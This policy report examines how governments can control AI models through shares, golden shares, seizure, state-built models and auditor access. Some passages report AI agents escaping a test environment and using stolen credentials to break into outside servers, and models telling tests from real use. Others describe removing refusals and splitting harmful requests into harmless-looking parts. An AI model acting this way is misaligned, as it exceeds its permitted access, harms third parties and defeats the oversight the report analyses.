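# State control over AI models as a means of enforcing safety and preventing misuse

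## What a state can control in an AI model, and what that is meant to achieve

State control over an AI model is a government's power to decide how the model behaves, who may run it, or whether anyone may run it at all. A government can get some of that power by owning the company that built the model, by holding a copy of the model, or by law alone, through a right to examine models or forbid their use. Supporters want state control to make developers obey safety rules and to keep people from using AI to do serious harm. How reasonable these hopes are depends on exactly what the state controls, which is hard to judge without knowing how developers make a model and serve it to the public.

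### How developers make and serve a model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are developed in stages. Developers first collect an immense amount of text, images and other data, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. Then, in pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months running the data through a neural network, a very large web of connected calculating units. When the network gets an example wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections so that the network does a little better. These strengths are numbers called weights, and once training has fixed them, they determine how the model responds to whatever a user types.

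Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of material, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Most of its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests, are added at one of two stages. During fine-tuning, developers can teach the model to refuse. Later, when they build it into a product with a chat window and web access, they can add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. The data, the code, the computing runs and these later adjustments make up the training pipeline. Taking a leading system through the whole pipeline from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

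Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. For each question, chips in a data centre perform a calculation using the model's weights, which do not change.

Neither a model's training code nor its weights contain a list of what the model will and won't do, so a minister who asks to "see the algorithm" may not find out from either. The code describes how the weights were produced, and there are far too many weights to read.

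### Having the weights, the algorithm, or neither

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one ordinary external drive. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental firm Vast.ai, lists one server with eight top-end Nvidia chips as the requirement for running the model. Users can rent such a server.

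*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, stresses that anyone with the weights and such a server can immediately run and fine-tune the model without doing any research of their own. They would not have the filters, which remain on the developer's machines. The weights do include the model's refusals, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these and pass on an unrestricted version.

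*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data as well as the weights. An inspector with only the weights therefore has no record of how the developer trained them. Large-scale use is also expensive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models need a hundred times more computing power to run. A thief who wanted to serve as many people as the leading companies do would then pay far more for inference than the original training cost. This would make it hard to set up a rival service on that scale, but it would do less to stop a few people with one rented server, unless the harmful task itself needed a great deal of computing.

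The algorithm comprises the design of the network, the training methods and the techniques for cleaning data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. But an algorithm is useless to someone without chips, data and skilled engineers. Their example is the technique of rewarding a model for answers that people prefer. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, though they could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. Algorithms are also harder to collect than weights, which are stored in a file. The know-how is spread across code, documents and researchers' memories, and some of it could be explained in a short conversation, so a state that wants the algorithm needs the staff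 as well as the hard drives.

A person with neither can still query the model through its public service and look for wordings that get past the safeguards. They can also try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Closed and open-weight models

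A closed model's weights stay with the developer and its hosts, so users can reach the model only as a service. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight releases are less open than the term "open source" implies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral published Large 4 on the download site Hugging Face after three extra weeks of training, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. An examiner testing the model a month earlier would have seen a weaker version.

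With a closed model, one company keeps the weights, decides who gets access and can send a fix to every user at once. Buytaert writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that open weights "unbundle" this control. One organisation trains the model, a second distributes it, a third fine-tunes it, and a fourth connects it to a customer database. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the United States telecommunications agency NTIA, developers who publish weights can no longer control users or see what they do, and they cannot take the weights back.

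### Four kinds of control

Control over an AI model covers at least four separate powers, and a state can have any of them without the others.

**Owning the company** lets the state appoint managers and tell them what to train, but it does not give officials possession of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes closed models running on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many places at once. A ministry could own every share in a developer whose weights sit on another firm's machines abroad. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that nominal ownership of digital assets can make a country appear to be in control while leaving it little real choice.

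**Holding the weights**, or custody, means having physical and technical control of a copy, which a state can do without owning shares in any company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) urges governments to take open-weight models and adapt them on classified data on isolated machines, so that no supplier can withdraw or restrict them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise advises dependent states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them. Both arguments concern a state that, as a customer, fears losing its supply. They apply poorly to safety, because weights are a file, and holding one copy does not stop other people from using theirs. To stop everyone else from running a model through custody alone, a state would need to hold every copy.

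**The right to inspect** lets an outside auditor examine the model or its developer against stated criteria. Black-box access lets the auditor see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to its weights and internal workings. Either kind provides only information, so an auditor who discovers that a model gives good advice on culturing a pathogen cannot use this right to keep it off the market.

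**The right to stop release or use** is a legal power over other people's conduct. Buytaert observes that for open-weight models this means preventing the developer from publishing the weights, while for closed models it means preventing the provider from offering access. A state can hold this right without owning the model or having a copy of it. Without a right to inspect the model, though, the state has to rely on the developer's word, outside tests, or harm that has already happened.

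### The argument for state control

The case for using these powers to make AI safe is a chain of four steps:

1. The state gets access to the model and to the record of its training.
2. Access reveals the model's dangers.
3. The state can order a change that removes a danger, or can order the model out of use.
4. The order binds everyone who can run the model.

If all four steps work, the danger is gone, but if any one fails, the others do not make up for it. Suppose that each step works 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked. The whole chain then works 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an improvement in one step, such as a better test, helps the whole chain less than it seems to.

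The first step depends mostly on law and money. The second depends on science that is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. The third step assumes that the repair works. Developers train models against known tricks for getting round safeguards, but attackers keep finding new ones.

The nature of what is being controlled matters most at the fourth step. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work tolerably well on things that are material and traceable, and that published weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges. It proposes governing the chips. *AI Security Priorities* sees some hope in hardware that would lock weights in, so that states could verify one another's promises about who runs a model. Such hardware could strengthen the fourth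 step for closed models, but it would not affect weights already on the internet.

Buytaert, who favours open weights, would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do. As in the fourth step, the government would also have to provide clear evidence that blocking the release would reduce that danger rather than move access to another country or download site.

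### Obedience at home and prevention of misuse

Domestic compliance means that developers and operators within a state's jurisdiction obey its rules. Misuse means deliberate use of a model to cause harm, whether by private users, people who steal the model or the state itself. A state can achieve domestic compliance without preventing misuse.

A state could get every AI developer in the country to obey a safety rule and still not prevent the misuse that the rule is meant to stop. For example, a country might ban AI services from helping anyone break into hospital computers. Auditors could test every service and find that it refuses, and the ministry could accurately report full compliance. A blackmailer in the capital could still download a foreign open-weight model, rent a server, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and use its help to carry out an attack that destroys a hospital's records.

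The blackmailer might not need the foreign model. A known trick is to split a harmful task into requests that look harmless. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which of its wires must touch to start the engine. Each answer is ordinary mechanical advice, but together they explain how to start a car without its key.

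Securing compliance and preventing misuse have different standards of success. A state that gets ninety-nine developers out of a hundred to obey its rules has done well on compliance, but a determined person can still misuse the most permissive model within reach. Domestic rules can nonetheless reduce misuse, because many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and taking a model off the main download sites significantly hinders casual offenders. The rules do least against skilled and motivated people, who are the main worry where the possible harm is very large. If the state itself gives the harmful order, the misuse happens through compliance.

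### Four cases

The steps of the chain a government can use depend largely on where the developer is and whether the model's weights are public. A host state has legal power over the developer, while a user state has people who use a model developed elsewhere. For Mistral's Large 4, France is the host state, and any other country where people use the model is a user state. A foreign open-weight model is easier for a user state to examine than a foreign closed one, but access to it is harder to restrict. The table shows which steps are available in each case but does not assess how well states use them.

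| Case | 1. Access | 2. Finding dangers | 3. Ordering a change | 4. Binding everyone who can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developer, closed weights | Available in full: weights, staff and training record | Available, within the limits of current tests | Available: the developer and its hosts can update or withdraw the service | Largely available, unless someone steals the weights; distillation can still copy some abilities |
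| Domestic developer, open weights | Available in full, before and after release | Available, but tests must also cover versions that others have altered | Available before release; afterwards the developer can only offer a new version | Available before release; afterwards the order reaches domestic firms and download sites, but not every private or foreign copy |
| Foreign developer, closed weights | Inputs and outputs only, unless the developer or host state grants more | Partly available, through black-box tests | Indirect: the state can set conditions for its own market or block the service there | Available only against lawful providers and users at home |
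| Foreign developer, open weights | Weights available by download; training record usually missing | Available through black-box and white-box tests, without the full training history | Available for the state's own copy and those of domestic firms | Not available: private copies and foreign users stay out of reach |

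## Taking ownership of a developer, its weights or a state-built model

A government that wants more say over AI than the law gives it can acquire shares in a developer, hold a special share with a veto, seize the company or a copy of its weights, or build a model itself. These options differ greatly in cost and in what they let the state decide.

| Option | Does the state choose what to train? | Can it stop a release? | Does it hold the weights? |
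|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | No, beyond its share of the votes | No | No |
| Special share with a veto | No | Yes, if the veto covers releases | No |
| Seizure of the company | Yes, as long as the staff stay | Yes | Yes |
| Seizure of a copy of the weights | No | No, because the developer keeps its own copy | Yes |
| State-built model | Yes, within its budget | Yes | Yes |

Each row applies to one developer at a time. A state that owned OpenAI would have no say, as its owner, over Google.

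### Shares in a developer

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) examines which kinds of ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a small shareholder's vote has little influence. In August 2025 the United States government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel and became its largest shareholder. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Under the terms that Intel announced, the government gets no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. It also gets no special right to information, so it would learn less about the company than a safety inspector with a right of entry.

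President Trump extended the idea to AI on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting a government stake to officials for months. In July the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake was 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The government would pay nothing, and a new public wealth fund would hold the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported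 that the talks were at a very early stage and that OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share AI's profits with the public.

A shareholder with 5% of the votes cannot stop a model's release but has a reason to want it. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the US government a vested interest in decisions about whether to hold back the company's models. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that news of the offer came days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6.

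At this size the money is probably too small to sway a national treasury. If a delay took a tenth off OpenAI's value, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper. The politics could matter more, since a president who had promised voters a dividend from AI would have to explain why it had shrunk. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) cites Norway as a warning. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies, but this does not seem to have made them greener, and the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies might welcome a small state stake as political insurance, and argues that any such deal should rule out exemptions from model-safety regulation.

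Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public stake in large AI companies that is big enough to influence how they are run. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would take 50% of each company's stock through a one-time tax. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would pay in newly issued shares, as the think tank American Action Forum points out, so the public's actual stake would depend on how the 50% is calculated. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the public half, because issuing 50 would give it only a third.

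The new shares would be divided among share classes in the same proportions as the existing ones. This matters because technology founders often keep a class of shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta with a minority of its stock. A seven-member commission, with one seat for an expert in AI safety, would vote the public's shares. Sanders's essay on the plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also calls for equal representation on company boards. With half the votes and half the board seats, the commission could block a release that came before the board but could not force through a safety measure that the other half opposed.

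The commissioners would have to promote public safety and financial solvency at once. In his press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator promises an annual dividend of 5%, or more than $1,000 for every American, which comes to $350 billion a year on a $7 trillion fund. A safety decision that cut the companies' value by a tenth would therefore cost the public $35 billion a year. The state would have real power over the companies through its stake, but also a much stronger reason not to use it. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

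### A special share with a veto

A special share, or golden share, lets a state block certain company decisions or appoint a director, however little of the company it owns. China has used small stakes in this way in its technology industry. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba.

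The United States also has a golden share, in U.S. Steel. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the Trump administration demanded it as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company. The share lets the government veto certain decisions, including closing production sites. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI providers.

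For an AI developer, the veto might cover releasing a new model, publishing weights or moving them abroad. It would be harder to draft than a veto over closing a steelworks, because a closure is easy to see. A developer can change a model with a few weeks of extra training, as Mistral did with Large 4 just before publishing it, so the contract would have to define how much change makes a new model. The share would also have to include a right to inspect. Even then, officials could hold back a dangerous model indefinitely but could not make anyone fix it.

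A golden share of this kind amounts to a licensing rule for a single company. A legislature could apply the same rule by law to every developer in the country without buying a stake in any of them.

### Control without ownership

The theory of soft nationalization predicts that governments will mostly take this second route. On this view, a government worried about national security gradually increases its control over AI companies. It might begin with reporting duties, then add security clearances for staff and restrictions on customers, and later direct how companies use their computing power. It stops when it has the control it wants, usually well short of ownership. A takeover would lead to a dispute over compensation and leave officials running consumer products that do not interest them. Some of the largest developers are also part of much bigger companies, such as Google, and would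 be difficult to separate from them.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to increase its control over AI developers in three stages. First the government would demand information through reports and evaluations. Then it would require permission for some releases and restrict who could use the most dangerous abilities. Finally it would draw developers into classified work and claim priority on their capacity. Seizure would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. An executive order of June 2026 belongs to the first stage, since it invites companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release.

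China has less need to seize its developers because it already has more ways to direct them. The Cairo Review lists several, including model registration, state purchasing, allocation of computing power and informal guidance from officials. It adds that a takeover could drive away the researchers and commercial customers who keep Chinese developers competitive.

There is strong evidence that a state can control AI models without owning them or their developer. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, although the government owned no part of the company.

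Critics of the theory reply that it treats AI as an ordinary strategic industry. They argue that officials would probably find a way around the legal and financial obstacles if they came to believe that the next model could decide a war or escape human control. That may be true, but it is less clear what a takeover would add by then. A company that needs the state's permission to release a model, choose its customers and assign staff to sensitive work is under state control whoever owns it. Ownership would also let the state direct research from inside the company, but this depends on researchers, who can leave.

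### Seizing a company or its weights

An American president cannot take over a company on his or her own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authorization from Congress. Even if Congress authorized a seizure, the government would owe the owners fair compensation, which for OpenAI would be $852 billion at its March valuation.

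A copy of the weights would be far easier to take, since it fits on a disk drive, but it would soon be out of date. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on several years of technical work at a leading developer to imagine how a seizure might unfold. The essay followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, and its invented scenario escalates step by step:

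1. The government forces a developer to supply an existing model on official terms. Within three months competitors have something better, and within a year capable amateurs may be running something better at home.
2. The government obtains the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance requests. The refusals are in the weights, so officials cannot get rid of them by switching off a filter.
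3. The government orders a version without the refusals. The developer delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual, and several senior researchers resign.
4. Investors take fright, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and closer supervision, which slow the work further.

The state ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

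The mechanism behind this decline is plausible because developers have no established method for building a better model and rely heavily on a few people's judgement about which experiments to trust and why a training run has gone wrong. jhallard notes that Meta hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still failed to catch up. A government that takes over a developer can't make researchers stay or work late, even though it can replace the chief executive.

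A state can seize computing power more easily than expertise, but it needs expertise to use that computing power. It would need few chips to run a seized model but a great many to train a successor. jhallard estimates that a state could hand an existing data centre to a different developer within weeks, if that developer knew how to use it. New chips would take months or years to arrive.

The scenario assumes a single reluctant company whose rivals remain free to compete. A government that took over every leading developer at once would leave staff fewer places to go, although they could still move abroad or retire. Developers are also trying to automate as much of their research as they can, which may weaken the staff's position further. jhallard concedes that a company run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier to command than one that relied on 200 irreplaceable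 people. A government that waited a few years might therefore find seizure more practical than it is now.

How much a seized model's age matters depends on what the state wants it for. Last year's model won't satisfy an intelligence agency that needs the best available hacking tool. But a safety regulator still has to worry about old models, because they can give the same help with a pathogen as on the day they were released. Even if the regulator seized every copy, it would have to stop the company from training a replacement, and a rival might release an equally capable model a few months later. Each copy the government keeps also gives thieves another target.

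### The case for full public ownership

The strongest reason for a state to own a whole developer is to decide what it trains next. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the state to have that power, but only if the companies fail as businesses (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). They think failure is a real possibility, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Under their proposal, if investors lost faith, the government would take over the research as national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities.

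Public owners could then stop paying for near-identical training runs at rival companies and limit the resources for training according to its costs and benefits to the public. None of the shareholding proposals would give the state this much influence over how quickly AI advances. Waiting for a collapse would also reduce the compensation the state has to pay.

But a collapse in share prices has little to do with danger. A developer with a profitable and dangerous model would stay private, while the state took on one that had run out of money. The plan would also bring salaries into line with civil service pay, and Schneier and Sanders accept that unhappy employees could leave. If any well-funded private developer survived, the departures that jhallard describes would probably follow. Schneier and Sanders also hope that public models would be "open". If that meant publishing the weights,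 the government could not withdraw a model that turned out to be harmful.

Others object to the concentration of power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, Lichtenberg reports.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has put the essential material of a dangerous technology under public ownership once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and a near-monopoly on making them. Congress relaxed these controls in 1954, when it let private companies build and run reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the government. In 1964 it let them own the fuel as well.

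The government did not need to own nuclear material to control it. After 1964 it kept control through licences, guards, inspections and detailed records of who held how much. This supports the view that a state can control a dangerous technology without owning it, at least when the technology depends on something inspectors can count.

Model weights are much harder to account for than nuclear fuel. A reactor operator who returned leased fuel no longer had it, and an inspector could measure whatever was left. A company that hands over its weights can keep a perfect copy, and an inspector would find nothing missing. The US government also had almost nobody to buy out in 1946, because it had paid for the nuclear plants itself during the war, whereas private investors have paid for most of the AI industry.

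Weights, like bomb designs, are information, so the secrecy rules in the 1946 Act are a closer parallel, though not an encouraging one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet agent in 1945, before the Act existed, and no rule about ownership or secrecy could get the design back. The Soviet Union still needed four more years to find uranium, build reactors and test its own bomb, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only a suitable server to run the model.

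Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because they are physical and traceable. According to the Cairo Review, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects even this comparison because the same chips are also used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. A state that owned them all would also own much of the country's ordinary computing.

### A model of the state's own

A state can avoid a fight with private owners by training a model itself. It then has the weights, the staff and the complete training record from the beginning, which owning shares in a developer does not provide. But it may not be able to afford a model that people will want to use. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that paid $300 million to match the leaders today would need between $1.2 billion and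 $3.7 billion to match them again in two years.

Money alone would not make such a state independent. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws on the Sovereign AI Index, which the think tank Center for a New American Security published in April 2026, and reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading models. It concludes that most states can realistically control how they run models and what data they put into them, but cannot train new ones as fast as the leaders.

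Switzerland has come closer than most countries to building a model from scratch. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. They also published the training code and data preparation tools, so an examiner can check how they made it. They trained it in Switzerland, but on chips from the American company Nvidia. Because they published the weights, the Swiss state cannot decide who runs Apertus or prevent anyone from altering it.

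In 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million, then about US$50 million, to a national programme for language models suited to South-East Asia. Several models in the resulting SEA-LION series are further-trained versions of open-weight models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. This saves most of the cost of pre-training, but Singapore does not have the full record of how the developers made the original models, and its versions may inherit any hidden faults in them.

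Funding private companies may not produce a national alternative either. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reports, based on freedom-of-information disclosures, that more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund are American-owned.

Even excellent safeguards in a state-built model would apply only to that model's users. If Switzerland trained Apertus to refuse requests for help with fraud, a fraudster in Zurich could use a different model. To prevent that, the government would have to regulate the other model, which it could have done without building Apertus.

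## Giving auditors legal access to a developer

A state that wants to regulate a developer's model first needs a legal right to examine it. The legislature has to decide which models the right covers, when audits happen, who conducts them, what the auditors may see, who may read their reports, and what happens after a bad result.

The European Union has settled most questions of auditor access by law. Its AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on agreements with developers. The American executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit advanced models 30 days before release. In September, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI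 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models by arrangement with their developers. China requires developers to file public-facing models with the authorities before launch.

| Decision | EU: AI Act | US: June order and Accord | UK: AI Security Institute |
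|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Models that companies submit; the Accord covers its six signatories | Models that companies submit |
| When? | Mainly at or after release | 30 days before release; no finishing date for Accord audits | Often before release |
| Who audits? | AI Office staff or experts it appoints | Government reviewers; under the Accord, auditors hired by the companies | The institute's staff |
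| What may they see? | Documents, the model and its source code | What the company agrees to show | What the company agrees to show |
| Who reads the result? | The Commission, in confidence | Depends on the agreement | The institute and the developer; the public sees some results |
| What follows a bad result? | Ordered changes, withdrawal or fines | No penalty | No penalty |

### Which models the right covers

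The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold.

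This test is attractive because a developer can work out the answer before training starts. But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate over time. If algorithms kept improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, halving the necessary computing power every eight months, then after two years a developer could match a model on the threshold with an eighth of the calculations. Distillation could reduce the number further. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list, but it would first have to become aware of the model.

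The Accord applies to the six companies that signed it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), whatever the size of their models. This avoids the measurement problem, but another company that trained an equally dangerous model would have made no commitments under it.

### When the audit happens

Auditors can examine a model during training, before the developer's own staff use it, before release, or afterwards. An early audit can prevent more harm, but the model may still change, as Mistral's Large 4 did shortly before its release.

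A model can do damage before the public has it, although auditing just before release makes sense if the main worry is misuse by the public. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the download site Hugging Face, looking for information they needed for a task. An inspector who arrived only when a model was ready for customers could miss such a break-in.

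It is unclear how well EU law covers this period. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. A developer could resist by arguing that its agents were still in testing.

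The American 30-day review comes before release but leaves reviewers little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying only whether AI was speeding up the company's own research (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A government reviewer would have less than half that time and would also want to examine risks from pathogens and hacking.

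*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, describes two proposals in Congress that would change the timing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use instead of starting from nothing a month before launch.

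### Who carries it out

The Commission can send its own staff or appoint independent experts. It has said the AI Office has more than 125 staff in total, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's visit to Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks, that comes to roughly 27 person-weeks. If all 36 EU evaluators spent 44 weeks a year on studies of that size and did nothing else, they would finish fewer than 60. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 providers in its first month of enforcement, so each could expect about two such studies a year. That capacity might be enough if the office concentrated on the few providers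 with the most capable models, but it would not be enough to examine every new version for every serious danger.

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Governments and companies draw on the same small pool of specialists. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, while partnering with the British institute and giving technical help to the AI Office.

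Under the Accord, the companies choose the auditors. The text they signed in September had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

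The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is a well-known example of what can go wrong when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Enron had hidden large debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect auditors.

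Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture also has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, and an accountancy regulator would probably want to examine that connection.

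METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. But METR still needs developers to let it in and their staff to talk openly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

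OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not describe the misconduct or connect it with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

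The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access.

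An outsider can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential files while doing useful work with an auditor. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an engineer who saw METR's contact leave the building with a security guard will think harder before answering an auditor's question.

A statute could help by defining what staff may tell an auditor and protecting those who speak. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It does not give the same protection to employees who talk to a private evaluator such as METR, so a government inspector would have an advantage even if both asked the same questions.

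### What auditors may see

The AI Act grants access in two steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. For this it can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." Source code alone reveals little about how a model behaves, and the article does not mention weights. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include them, but a developer could contest that.

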